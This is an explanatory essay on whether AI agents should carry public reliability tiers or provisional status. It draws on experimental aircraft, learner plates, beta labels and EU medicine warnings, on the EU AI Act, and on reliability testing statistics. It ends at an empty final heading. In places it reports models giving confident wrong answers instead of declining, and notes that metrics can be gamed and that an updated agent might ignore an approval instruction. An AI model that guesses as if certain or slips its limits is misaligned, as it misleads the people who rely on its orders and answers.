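# Should AI agents publicly signal their reliability tier or provisional status?

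## What a public status mark for an AI agent would say

A public status mark for an AI agent shows people or other machines how far someone has tested the agent and found it dependable. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, buying things or changing code, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Experimental aircraft and, in many countries, new drivers' cars already carry similar marks, and software companies put the word "beta" on programs they are still testing. Whether AI agents should carry one too is an open question, and it matters most to people who have to deal with an agent they did not choose.

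A small manufacturer of water pumps might let an agent order its parts. The agent emails a sales clerk at a bearing distributor to ask for 4,000 sealed bearings, negotiates the price and accepts a delivery date. The clerk can't tell from the polite, fluent email whether the agent has placed thousands of correct orders or is in its first month. If she knew it was new, she would check the factory's last order, which was for 400 bearings, read the new order back line by line, and phone someone before the lorry left, whereas she would probably just ship an order from a well-tested agent.

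The manufacturer is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The clerk is the *counterpart*, a person or another agent who deals with the agent from outside. She is dealing with a *deployment*, which is one agent as its owner has set it up, with a given model version, tools, permissions and limits. If two manufacturers run the same model but only one gives it a spending cap and access to stock records, a good test result for that deployment is weak evidence about the other.

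A *reliability tier* is a step on a scale of how dependably an agent has worked, in tests or in use, within stated limits. *Provisional status* is a temporary, restricted standing that an agent holds until it meets stated conditions. For example, an agent might need a human's approval for any order above €2,000 until it has placed 500 orders with no wrong quantity. The *assessor*, who may be the owner or an independent body, tests the agent and vouches for the result. A tier holds only for a *validity window*, which is a period or a set of conditions that must stay unchanged. If the manufacturer swaps in a new model in March, a tier from February may no longer be valid.

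### Four things the clerk might want to know

A label could show the clerk that she is dealing with an AI (*AI disclosure*). It could identify who is responsible for the agent, so she knows who will pay and whom to call; various agent identity projects work on this. It could show the agent's *autonomy tier*, meaning how much it does without human approval. Or it could show how reliable the agent has proved to be. A status mark covers reliability, and the other three facts can't substitute for it.

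Autonomy is the easiest to mistake for reliability, because it also comes in levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and used a five-level autonomy scale based on the user's role, from operator at level 1 through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at level 5. Perplexity's browser agent Comet operated at levels 4 to 5, the highest in the index. The researchers found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no third-party testing. Its high level reflected how Perplexity had designed the product and required no proof of reliability. A clerk who saw a "level 5" badge on the ordering agent would learn that probably no human at the factory had checked the order. She would want to know that, but she still wouldn't know whether the order was right.

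Capability is harder to separate from reliability, since a more capable agent does get more things right, but tests of factual knowledge show how the two can differ. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at its high setting, had a rate of 4%. The firm's November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Both are among the strongest models on the market. If the clerk asks which grease the bearings need and the agent doesn't know, a model like Gemini 4 Argon will nearly always say so, while one like GPT-6.2 Astra will name a grease more often than not.

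On the same test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, answered 79% of the questions correctly, the best accuracy of any model. It also had the best net score, 67, which is correct answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions. Of the 21 questions in every hundred that it did not get right, it therefore answered about 12 wrongly, which means it guessed on more than half of what it did not know. The same rate was only 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model to judge by its name (1.7 billion parameters).

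These rates are not reliability tiers. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all answers are wrong, and a model that knows almost nothing can get an excellent rate by declining every question. The test also covers models without tools, while the ordering agent can look things up in a catalogue. The rates do show that the clerk cannot infer from an agent's strong general ability how it will behave when it does not know the answer. Part of the reason is how developers have graded models. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers reward a model for attempting every question.

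The number also depends on who measures it. When OpenAI launched an earlier Astra model, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. By late afternoon the same page gave 2%, according to archived copies that Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared. OpenAI described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available model performs. Its measure is different from Artificial Analysis's, so neither figure refutes the other. But a clerk who saw "2%" on one badge and "59%" on another could not tell that the gap came partly from the different ways of measuring.

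For agents, as opposed to bare models, the fullest attempt at a definition comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering and split reliability into four parts:

- consistency: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats the same task
- robustness: it copes when a tool fails or someone rephrases a request
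- predictability: its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds
- safety: when it does fail, the harm stays small

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how far this is from capability. They run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes, and average the results over all tasks. An agent that gets the same order right in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that gets it wrong every time scores a perfect 1. The high score makes sense because the clerk can work around an agent that always garbles part numbers, by checking them, far more easily than one that does so unpredictably. She would still rather have an agent that is consistently right, so a badge should not show a consistency score by itself.

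Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a general assistant benchmark and a simulated customer-service desk. Over those two years, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is close to what a parts supplier would worry about. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than today's best, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed since.

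Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that is right nine times in ten is useful if the factory's buyer approves every order and catches the errors, but it is a serious problem for the distributor's warehouse if nobody approves the orders. Ideally, the clerk would know both how reliable the agent is and whether someone approves its orders.

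### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, roughly the companies that build AI systems and put them on the market, to design any system that deals directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mentions a grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026, but it covered only the machine-readable marking of generated content.

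The European Commission reads the duty fairly broadly for agents. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) name agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts and execute purchases, and call on them to disclose that they are AI and whom they act for. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. If this reading holds, a clerk in the EU should learn two of her four facts: that she is dealing with an AI and that it acts for the pump manufacturer. The rule protects only people, so if the distributor replaced the clerk with an AI sales agent and no human ever saw the exchange, Article 50(1) would not apply.

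According to the guidelines, the notice is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. But it isn't required to include the test results, error rate or length of service that the clerk would need for that. Knowing that the buyer is an AI lets her adjust to AI buyers in general but doesn't help her tell a good one from a bad one.

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, note that the Act leaves open what people should be told beyond the fact that they are dealing with an AI. Their experiment suggests that the wording matters. They had 1,395 people bid in a live auction in which both sides pay their bids and only the higher bidder wins the prize. With the actual opponent held constant, telling people that they faced, or might face, an AI trained to play optimally lowered the median price by 8.8% of the prize's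 value. The plain label "an AI" had no detectable effect. The result is only a hint about what a reliability tier would do, because bidding against a rival is very different from ordering parts and nobody in the study saw a reliability label.

The nearest thing in EU law to a public quality mark is the CE marking, which appears on toys and electrical goods to show that they conform to EU rules. High-risk AI systems must carry it, in digital form if the system is digital, according to the European Commission's *Article 48* page. The marking has no grades, and an agent that buys bearings would not normally count as high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the obligations for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated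 products.

The AI Act does not require an ordering agent to display how reliable it is. It is harder to rule out such a requirement outside the EU. In the United States, *Market Development* (2024), from the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treated grading as a possible way to help a market develop. It suggested that public or private bodies could grade AI systems or certify them for trustworthiness, and gave voluntary schemes as models.

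### Four designs

Anyone who wants to act on this has four basic options. The first is to have no mark and leave the clerk with whatever disclosure the law already requires. A second design marks only provisional agents, as a learner's plate marks only learners. A third marks only agents that have passed. NTIA's example is ENERGY STAR, a US label that companies may put on a product only if it meets strict requirements for energy efficiency. The fourth is a full scale, for which NTIA's closest example is LEED, a rating for green buildings that runs from certified through silver and gold to platinum. (Even LEED's lowest grade is a pass. A full scale for agents would need a step for the ones that have not passed anything yet.)

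| Design | Clerk sees, if the agent is in its first month | Clerk sees, if the agent has passed its tests | What a missing mark could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing at all |
| Provisional agents only | "Provisional" | Nothing | The agent has passed, or its owner left the sign off |
| Validated agents only | Nothing | "Validated" | The agent is new, or failed, or never applied |
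| Full scale | The lowest tier | The tier it earned | The owner is not taking part |

The designs differ most in the last column. If only beginner agents carry a mark, the clerk will relax when she sees none, so an owner can put her at ease by doing nothing. An owner would have to forge a mark to mislead her if only validated agents carried one, because she would stay cautious when she saw no mark.

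Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on a "Loyal Agent" trustmark, where some participants favoured three tiers and others a single pass-or-fail standard. Loyalty means that the agent serves its principal's interests. It is related to reliability but doesn't guarantee it, since a perfectly loyal agent can still order ten times too many bearings by mistake.

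The case for a mark starts with the clerk, who bears some of the consequences when an order goes wrong but had no say in the choice of agent and knows almost nothing about it. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them, and no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI for 21 (this was before the EU duty took effect). A mark would let her check the beginner's order for 4,000 bearings carefully and stop double-checking agents that have proved reliable. It might also give owners a reason to test their agents properly, if a better tier brought faster service and fewer phone calls. NTIA similarly argues that certification in general could enlarge the market for trustworthy AI by closing gaps in what buyers know.

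One objection to a public mark is that perhaps no one can fill it in honestly. Reliability has several parts, and a single tier obscures the differences between them. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their own overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. They also warn that developers can game such metrics and that a good score could give a false sense of security. A tier applies to one deployment and can become outdated with the next model update. Somebody also has to award it, and NTIA reports that gaining enough legitimacy is a major challenge for any certifier. The clerk may stop noticing the badge after a week, send an agent marked as a beginner to the back of the queue, or quote it a higher price because it looks easy to exploit. There is also an objection of principle, raised in the debate over labelling self-driving cars, that a warning sign leaves bystanders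 to adapt to a machine that its owner could have tested for longer before releasing it.

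## What comes with the mark on experimental aircraft, new drivers' cars, beta software and new medicines

Whether it is fair to make bystanders adapt to a beginner depends partly on what else is required of the beginner. A learner driver in Britain must display a plate and have an experienced driver in the next seat, while a website with "beta" under its logo may have no requirements beyond the word itself. Five questions are useful for comparing such marks: who must display the mark, who should read it, what restrictions come with it, what ends it, and what happens to people who leave it off.

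### Experimental aircraft

In the United States, "experimental" is a legal category of aircraft that includes prototypes, racing planes and planes that amateurs build, mostly from kits. The NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, counted nearly 33,000 amateur-built planes. These planes don't have to meet the federal design standards that factory-built planes normally meet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its representative reviews the builder's documents, inspects the finished plane once and issues a certificate.

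The operator of an experimental aircraft must display the word "experimental" near each entrance to the cabin or cockpit, in letters two to six inches high. This US federal rule, set out in the eCFR's *Identification and Registration Marking*, also covers the words "limited", "restricted" and "provisional". A major 2025 reform of light-aircraft rules dropped "light-sport" from the list and kept the others.

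The mark on an experimental aircraft is meant for the person about to climb in. The letters are too small to read from the ground when the plane is overhead, and the rule exempts unmanned aircraft, which have no passengers to warn. The rule gives builders a lot of choice in how the mark looks. *Hands, Mind, and Heart*, a guide from the Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents builders, shows two interiors with the word "experimental" embroidered into the upholstery. This complies with the rule, but a passenger might well mistake it for decoration.

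eCFR's *Aircraft having experimental certificates* also requires the pilot to tell each person on board that the plane is experimental, and to tell air traffic control when using its services. Controllers can't see the mark at the cabin door, so the pilot tells them by radio. An AI agent would similarly need more than a visible badge, because a distributor's order system can't use a badge meant for a sales clerk to read.

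Most of the protection comes from limits on where and how an experimental plane may fly. It must stay inside an assigned area until someone has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and has no hazardous characteristics. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, the pilot may fly only by day and in weather clear enough to fly by sight. Nobody may run an airline service with it. These limits protect people under the flight path, who will never see the word "experimental" by the plane's door.

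The limits that come with a label can change even when the label doesn't. For a long time the FAA could allow experimental planes over densely populated areas only for takeoff or landing. Since July 2026 it can allow certain experimental planes over such areas in every phase of flight, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*. A passenger who learned the old rule could now be wrong about what "experimental" implies.

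A new amateur-built plane starts with a test phase, usually 25 flight hours if the engine and propeller are an approved combination and 40 hours if they aren't. Builders can also complete a set of test tasks instead of counting hours. During this phase the plane must stay over thinly populated country and carry no passengers. The phase ends when the builder writes in the logbook that the tests are complete. The NTSB found that the builder did not have to submit a test plan or the resulting flight manual to the FAA, and it recommended that officials check the records. The builder therefore assessed their own plane, as the pump manufacturer would assess its own ordering agent if it declared the agent ready.

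An amateur-built plane keeps its "experimental" sign for life, even after it passes its tests. The sign identifies the kind of plane, so a passenger can't tell from it whether the plane has flown 41 hours or 4,000. The logbook records how far testing has progressed.

The "provisional" label, which applies to a manufacturer's new aircraft model before full approval, is closer to provisional status for an agent. eCFR's *Provisionally certificated civil aircraft* limits such a plane mainly to testing, crew training, market surveys and demonstrations for possible buyers. The plane may carry only people who have a proper interest in those flights or special permission, and the operator must tell them that it is provisionally certificated. If the manufacturer or the FAA decides that a change is necessary for safety, the plane may not fly until the change is made and approved. The provisional certificate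 expires after one or two years, depending on its class. An agent on the same terms would stop ordering as soon as its developer found a serious fault, and it could not stay provisional indefinitely.

An aviation lawyer at Shackelford, a US law firm, warns that breaking an experimental plane's operating limits can have consequences for the pilot, the owner and the aircraft's certificate. The plane can't legally fly without a valid certificate.

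The accident figures suggest that the word "experimental" is at least accurate. In 2010, amateur-built aircraft had 21.17 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, against 9.49 for comparable aircraft. The fatal accident rates were 5.27 and 1.56, and the NTSB put the fatal rate for amateur-built aircraft over the whole decade at about four times that of the comparable group. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2* found that amateur-built aircraft in Australia had three times the accident rate of similar factory-built aircraft between 1988 and 2010, and more than five times the rate of fatal and serious-injury accidents.

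More recent numbers are better but harder to compare. EAA (2026) reported 42 fatal accidents in the whole experimental category in the year to September 2025, one fewer than the ceiling the FAA had set. Of these, 29 involved amateur-built planes. *Fatal Accident Reduction* (Elliott, 2026) gave a record low of 0.61 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2025 for all US general aviation, which is roughly all flying outside the airlines and the military. The FAA had not yet finalised that figure. EAA's count is not a rate per flight hour, so these numbers don't show whether amateur-built planes have closed the gap.

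None of this measures whether the sign itself helps, since there is no group of amateur-built planes without it. The accident details are more useful for thinking about agents. Of 224 accidents with amateur-built planes in 2011, 32 happened in the test phase, including 10 on a new plane's first flight. Another 14 happened the first time someone flew a plane they had bought used. The accident pilots had at least as much overall flying experience as other pilots, but less in the type of plane they were flying. The ATSB found the same in Australia.

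In those 14 cases the combination of plane and pilot was new even though the plane wasn't. An agent that moves to another factory, with a different parts catalogue and a higher spending limit, is likewise a new deployment. Its reliability tier ought to lapse, or at least drop, when it moves, unlike the sign on a plane, which stays the same when the plane is sold.

### New drivers' cars

New South Wales, in Australia, has one of the most extensive systems of plates for new drivers. Learners display an L and may drive only with a fully licensed driver beside them. Those under 25 normally need to log 120 hours of practice, including 20 at night, before the driving test. Drivers who pass display a red P for at least a year. During that time they may not exceed 90 km/h, and those under 25 may carry no more than one passenger under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. They then display a green P for at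 least two years, with a top speed of 100 km/h. The alcohol limit is zero at every stage.

This is a scale of tiers, and drivers can be held back on it. Each suspension for unsafe driving adds six months to the green stage. A driver who leaves the plates off gets a fine and two demerit points. Four points are enough to suspend a red-P licence, so a red-P driver caught twice without plates can be suspended.

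Other drivers can read the plate and leave more room. Police officers can use it too, and that may matter as much. An officer who sees a red P at one in the morning on a car with three teenagers in the back knows that the driver is probably breaking the rules. Without the plate, she would have to stop the car and check the licence first. A payment system could enforce limits on agents in a similar way, by refusing any order above €2,000 marked "provisional" unless a human has approved it.

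Countries vary in how much they attach to the plate:

- In Ireland, newly qualified drivers display an N for two years. They have a lower alcohol limit than other drivers and lose their licence at seven penalty points, where others lose it at twelve.
- In France, new drivers display a red A for up to three years and may drive at 110 km/h on motorways where others may do 130. They also have a lower alcohol limit.
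- Northern Ireland long required an R plate for the first year after the test, together with a top speed of 45 miles an hour.
- In Great Britain, learners must display an L and can get up to six penalty points for failing to. The green P for people who have just passed is voluntary and restricts nothing.

New drivers in Great Britain can leave the green P off, so other drivers cannot tell whether the driver of a car without one is experienced. A scheme that marked only provisional agents would have the same weakness.

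Japan's mark for new drivers, unlike the others, places a legal duty on the people who see it. New drivers display the green and yellow mark for a year, and other drivers commit an offence if they cut in on a marked car or crowd it, except to avoid danger. A similar law for AI agents is hard to imagine, since it would mean fining people for being curt with software. But a weaker version is plausible, in which a supplier that sees a provisional mark has to query an obviously absurd order before shipping it.

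Beginners' restrictions also work without a plate. Most US states limit new drivers' night driving and passengers but don't require a mark on the car. (New Jersey requires decals, and researchers have disagreed about how much they reduced crashes.) A 2011 Cochrane review of such staged licensing found that crash rates among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year, after adjusting for other trends. Many of the programmes it covered had no plates, so most of that benefit must have come from teenagers doing less of the most dangerous kinds of driving, rather than from other drivers reading a sign.

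### Beta software and research previews

In software, "beta" originally meant a version that outsiders test before the real release. No law governs when a company must use the word, what it has to mean or when it must be removed. Google launched its email service Gmail as a beta in April 2004 and kept the label until July 2009, when the service had many millions of users. From 2007 Google also sold a business version, with "beta" still in the logo, and promised that it would be available 99.9% of the time.

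Google dropped Gmail's beta label largely because of a sales problem. It explained that large companies didn't want to run their business on software that sounded as if it was still on trial. For users who missed the label, Google added a setting that put the word "beta" back under the logo, though by then the word was no indication of whether the email would work.

AI companies have preferred the phrase "research preview". OpenAI released its browser agent Operator under that label in January 2025, at first only to US customers on its $200-a-month plan. Operator handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details and asked for approval before it completed an order. Anthropic tested a browser agent with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and blocked it from some kinds of sites, including financial services. These restrictions were sensible, but the companies chose them and could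 have dropped them at any time without anyone's permission.

The label was also shown to the principal and not to the counterpart, so it hardly served as a public status mark. A customer who opened Operator could read that it was a research preview, but a restaurant that got a booking from it, or a shop that got an order, would normally see only a visitor to its website. Likewise, if a pump manufacturer signed up for a preview of an ordering agent, the clerk at the bearing distributor would not know that the agent was new.

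Tesla brought the same approach to public roads. In October 2020 it began giving some customers "Full Self-Driving Beta", which steers, brakes and changes lanes but needs a driver who watches and can take over. For a while, customers needed a good score for careful driving to get access. In November 2022 Tesla opened the software to everyone in North America who had paid for it, with "Beta" still in the name. The label therefore outlasted the restriction on access, which is the reverse of how a learner's plate works. Cyclists and other drivers near these cars saw no label in either period.

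In spring 2024 Tesla changed the product's name from "Full Self-Driving Beta" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". "Supervised" is more useful to the driver than "beta" because it includes an instruction. But it is closer to an autonomy tier than a reliability tier, so the driver still doesn't know whether the car makes a dangerous mistake every hundred miles or every hundred thousand.

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla told drivers to pay attention, but the department argued that a disclaimer doesn't fix a misleading name by contradicting it. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that "Autopilot" was misleading and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped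 using the term in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the licence. Tesla then went to court to overturn the finding.

The case against Tesla was about an exaggerated product name. Nobody accused the company of failing to display a beginner's mark, because no such mark existed. AI agents are in roughly the same position now. A company that advertises an unreliable agent as "fully dependable" risks trouble under ordinary advertising law, but one that says nothing about reliability mostly does not. Adding a "beta" label may even help a company deflect blame.

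### New medicines

An inverted black triangle in a medicine's leaflet means that European regulators are watching the medicine more closely than usual. The EU introduced the symbol in 2013. It applies to medicines with a new active substance, new biological medicines such as vaccines, and some others for which regulators want more data, such as those approved early on the condition that the company complete further studies. Companies must print the triangle in the patient leaflet and in the product information for doctors, but not on the box.

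The triangle comes with a short printed request to report any side effects. This differs from the request on a learner's plate. Doctors can still prescribe the medicine and patients can still take it as usual, and regulators don't want them to stop over a symbol. Regulators want the reports because a trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 20,000. Once a few hundred thousand people have taken the medicine, somebody will notice the side effect and can report it.

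The triangle normally stays for five years, or until the company has met the conditions that regulators set, and regulators can extend that period. The leaflet is part of the medicine's official approval, so a company that left the triangle out would be selling the medicine in breach of that approval, and regulators could penalise it.

It is much less clear that the triangle works. The European Medicines Agency and the national regulators reviewed the scheme and found little or no increase in reports in the EU's database of side effects that they could attribute to the symbol. The effect is hard to measure because doctors tend to report more about new medicines anyway, but a large effect should have shown up.

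Many leaflets are thrown away unread, but patients don't depend on them. The company still has to run the safety studies that regulators have ordered and send in regular safety reports, and regulators can change the dosage advice or withdraw the medicine.

### How much of this would carry over to AI agents

| Mark | Who must display it | Who should read it | Restrictions | What ends it | If someone leaves it off |
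|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Experimental" on a US amateur-built plane | The operator | People about to board | No passengers and a remote area during tests; other flight limits afterwards | The test limits end when the builder signs the logbook; the word stays | Breach of federal rules |
| "Provisional" on a US aircraft | The operator | People about to board | Mainly tests, training and demonstrations | Full approval, or expiry | Breach of federal rules |
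| Red and green P in New South Wales | The new driver | Other drivers and police | Speed, alcohol, young passengers at night | At least three years, longer after suspensions | Fine and demerit points |
| "Beta" or "research preview" | Nobody | Users | Whatever the company chooses, often none | The company's decision | Nothing |
| Black triangle in the EU | The medicine's maker | Doctors and patients | None on use; extra studies and monitoring for the maker | Usually five years, or when conditions are met | Breach of the medicine's approval |

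The marks on experimental aircraft, new drivers' cars and new medicines come with rules that protect people even if nobody reads the mark. Passengers are kept off test flights whether or not they can read the warning on the aircraft, and a new driver whose P plate has fallen off still can't legally drink before driving. A beta label on software doesn't guarantee any such rules, so people who ignore it may have no other protection.

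That is a reason to design the restrictions on a provisional agent before designing its badge. But each older system also relies on something that isn't true of software.

A 40-hour test phase makes sense for a plane because a single aircraft has to fly all 40 hours. An ordering agent can run as a thousand copies and finish 500 orders in a morning. If those are all routine orders for the same bearing, they are weak evidence of what the agent will do when the part is out of stock or a supplier changes its units from pieces to boxes. The builders' option of working through a list of tasks would suit agents better than a count of hours or orders. Copying also makes failures bigger, because a fault in a popular agent reaches all its users at once, while a fault in a home-built plane usually stays in that plane. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because its self-driving beta could,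 among other things, roll through stop signs. However, Tesla could send all those cars the same fix over the air, which nobody can do for 33,000 separate planes.

Drivers get better with practice, and young drivers also mature, so three years on P plates is a reasonable requirement even without another test. An agent doesn't necessarily improve with time in service, and it can get worse overnight if its developer replaces the underlying model. The threat of suspension also gives a P-plate driver a reason to slow down. For an agent, the penalty has to fall on the owner or developer, who can change how it behaves. But they could also retire an agent with a bad record and start again under a new name, which is harder for a driver to do.

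A medicine hardly changes between year one and year four, and its maker needs approval for significant changes, so side-effect reports from different years can be combined into a single record. An agent could go through a dozen versions in five years, so reports about it could not be combined in the same way, and a fixed five-year mark would be far too crude. Reporting might still work better for agents than for medicines. A patient with a headache can't easily tell whether new tablets caused it. A clerk who ships 4,000 bearings to fill an agent's order and gets 3,600 back knows what went wrong, usually within days, but she has nowhere to report it.

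Beta software is the only one of the four that, like an AI agent, can be copied and updated overnight, and its mark is the weakest. The developer can at least change the mark as fast as it changes the product, but it can remove restrictions just as fast, so it matters what enforces them. If only an instruction in the settings of the pump manufacturer's agent tells it to get approval for payments above €2,000, a new version might ignore it, and the clerk would have no way of knowing. If the manufacturer's bank refuses larger payments without a human signature, the limit still applies after the update and protects the clerk even if she never notices the badge.

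## How an agent would earn a tier and lose it

A spending limit at the bank caps the damage from a bad order, but it doesn't show how often bad orders happen. To find that out, an assessor has to run the agent many times and count its mistakes. The assessor then has to decide how many mistakes each tier allows, and test the agent again when it changes.

### How many test orders are enough

Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent gets 98% of its orders right, and each batch of pumps takes ten orders for parts. If one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one batch in five would contain a mistake.

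A few correct test orders are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets only 90% of its orders right still has a 59% chance of getting five in a row right.

An agent with a true failure rate of p completes n independent orders without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 orders, that is about 5%, so an assessor who sees 300 flawless orders can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of flawless orders gives this upper limit approximately. At the same confidence level, 30 flawless orders only rule out failure rates above about 10%, and a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000.

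Good agents will often fail this kind of test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 orders without a mistake. The assessor could allow one mistake and lengthen the test to about 475 orders, which gives the same confidence and raises this agent's chance of passing to about 32%. To pass comfortably, an agent needs a failure rate several times lower than the limit. At 0.1%, it would pass the 300-order test about three times in four.

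Mediocre agents can also pass by luck. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt. If its owner enters it every month for a year, it has about a 45% chance of passing at least once. The record behind a tier should therefore include failed attempts.

The weakest assumption here is that the test orders are independent. If the agent misreads one supplier's catalogue, it will get every order from that catalogue wrong, and 300 clean orders won't reveal the fault if the test leaves that catalogue out. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) gives a rough correction for repeated samples, in which n samples with a correlation of ρ between them count as about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Applied to test orders, this formula reduces 300 orders with a correlation of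 only 0.1 to about ten independent ones. An assessor should therefore spread the 300 orders across different parts, suppliers, units and awkward replies.

It also matters whether the orders are real. A factory that places 40 orders a week would take seven and a half weeks to collect 300 real ones, and almost a year and a half to collect 3,000. Simulated orders are much faster to collect, but somebody has to build a simulated supplier that behaves like a real one.

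### What repeated tests have found

Rabanser and colleagues did this kind of testing with 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Where possible, they turned off the setting that makes a model's answers vary. Even so, agents often solved a task in some runs and failed it in others.

They also varied the tests by rephrasing each instruction in five ways, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing details such as field names and date formats. Most agents coped well with the tool failures and new formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. An ordering agent with this weakness might handle "reorder the 6204 bearings" correctly but get "we're running low on 6204s, buy more" wrong.

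The agents' stated confidence has become more accurate on average in recent models, but an agent can be perfectly calibrated without helping the factory's buyer decide which orders to check. For example, it could report 90% confidence in every order and get 90% of them right. Recent models are better at separating likely successes from likely failures on the customer-service tasks, but not noticeably better on the general ones.

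Most of the rule violations in the customer-service tests were of low or moderate severity, and severe ones were rare. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this pattern as common for agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. A tier based only on the number of mistakes would count a misspelt delivery note the same as a mistaken order for 40,000 bearings. An assessor of ordering agents could avoid this by failing any agent that orders ten or more times the requested quantity, even once.

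The test can also be wrong. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, and other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, and the agents then looked better calibrated. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Because an established test can have this many faulty tasks, a tier should come with the name and version of the test it is based on. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that rankings and deployment decisions can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the choice of judge.

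Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot into real use, but they don't say what the minimums should be. Their results are public in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a leaderboard that lists a score for overall reliability and one for each of the four parts. The pump manufacturer couldn't simply copy a score from it, because the researchers tested each model with their own set-up, tools and tasks.

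### A single percentage

Mouzouni proposes a simpler result, a "reliability level" for how far to trust one system on one kind of task. The assessor takes a set of questions with known answers and asks the system each one ten times. The assessor then groups answers that mean the same thing, and counts the question as a success if the most common answer is acceptable. The reliability level is the number of successes divided by one more than the number of questions.

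GPT-4.1's level on grade-school maths problems was 94.6%, which corresponds to 474 successes on 500 questions. Across five benchmarks and five models, levels ranged from 66.5% for the small GPT-4.1-nano on multiple-choice knowledge questions to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on a test of truthfulness. All five models are well behind today's best, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

The reliability level is an estimate, not a guarantee, and Mouzouni calculates that it overstates the true figure about half the time. A cautious assessor would instead publish the lower bound, which was 1.5 to 8.5 points below the estimate in these tests. The gap was largest for the programming test, where the estimate was 69.9% and the lower bound was 61.4%, because only 82 questions were available to set the level.

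The guarantee in Mouzouni's work applies to a shortlist of answers. "Conformal" calibration, a statistical method, uses questions with known answers to decide how long the shortlist has to be. With a target of 90%, the shortlist will contain an acceptable answer, or carry a warning that it may not, at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad system, as long as future questions resemble the calibration questions. But on three of the five benchmarks, GPT-4.1's shortlists carried the warning for 72% to 90% of the questions, including many that the model answered correctly, and a buyer who sees warnings that often will soon ignore them.

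For an ordering agent, the method would work best on a narrow decision, such as which part to buy and how many, given a stock record. Proposed orders are easy to group because two are the same if the part number and quantity match. The method is also cheap, at no more than about $84 for ten samples per question from GPT-4.1 on all five benchmarks. But Mouzouni tested only single questions and answers, with no negotiation, no tools that fail halfway and no suppliers who change the price during the exchange. The level also doesn't reflect how bad a wrong answer is. It describes the most common of ten answers, so an agent that orders on its first attempt may do slightly worse. On the truthfulness test, GPT-4.1's error rate was 3.4% with one attempt and 2.4% with a vote among ten.

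Somebody also has to decide which answers are acceptable, and a model can be an unreliable judge. Mouzouni found that GPT-4.1, asked once to judge an answer without an answer key, approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the system and the test. This makes the top score of 96.8% doubtful, since GPT-4.1 graded its own answers on that test. An assessor of ordering agents would do better to compare each order with what an experienced buyer would have ordered.

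### A profile instead of a score

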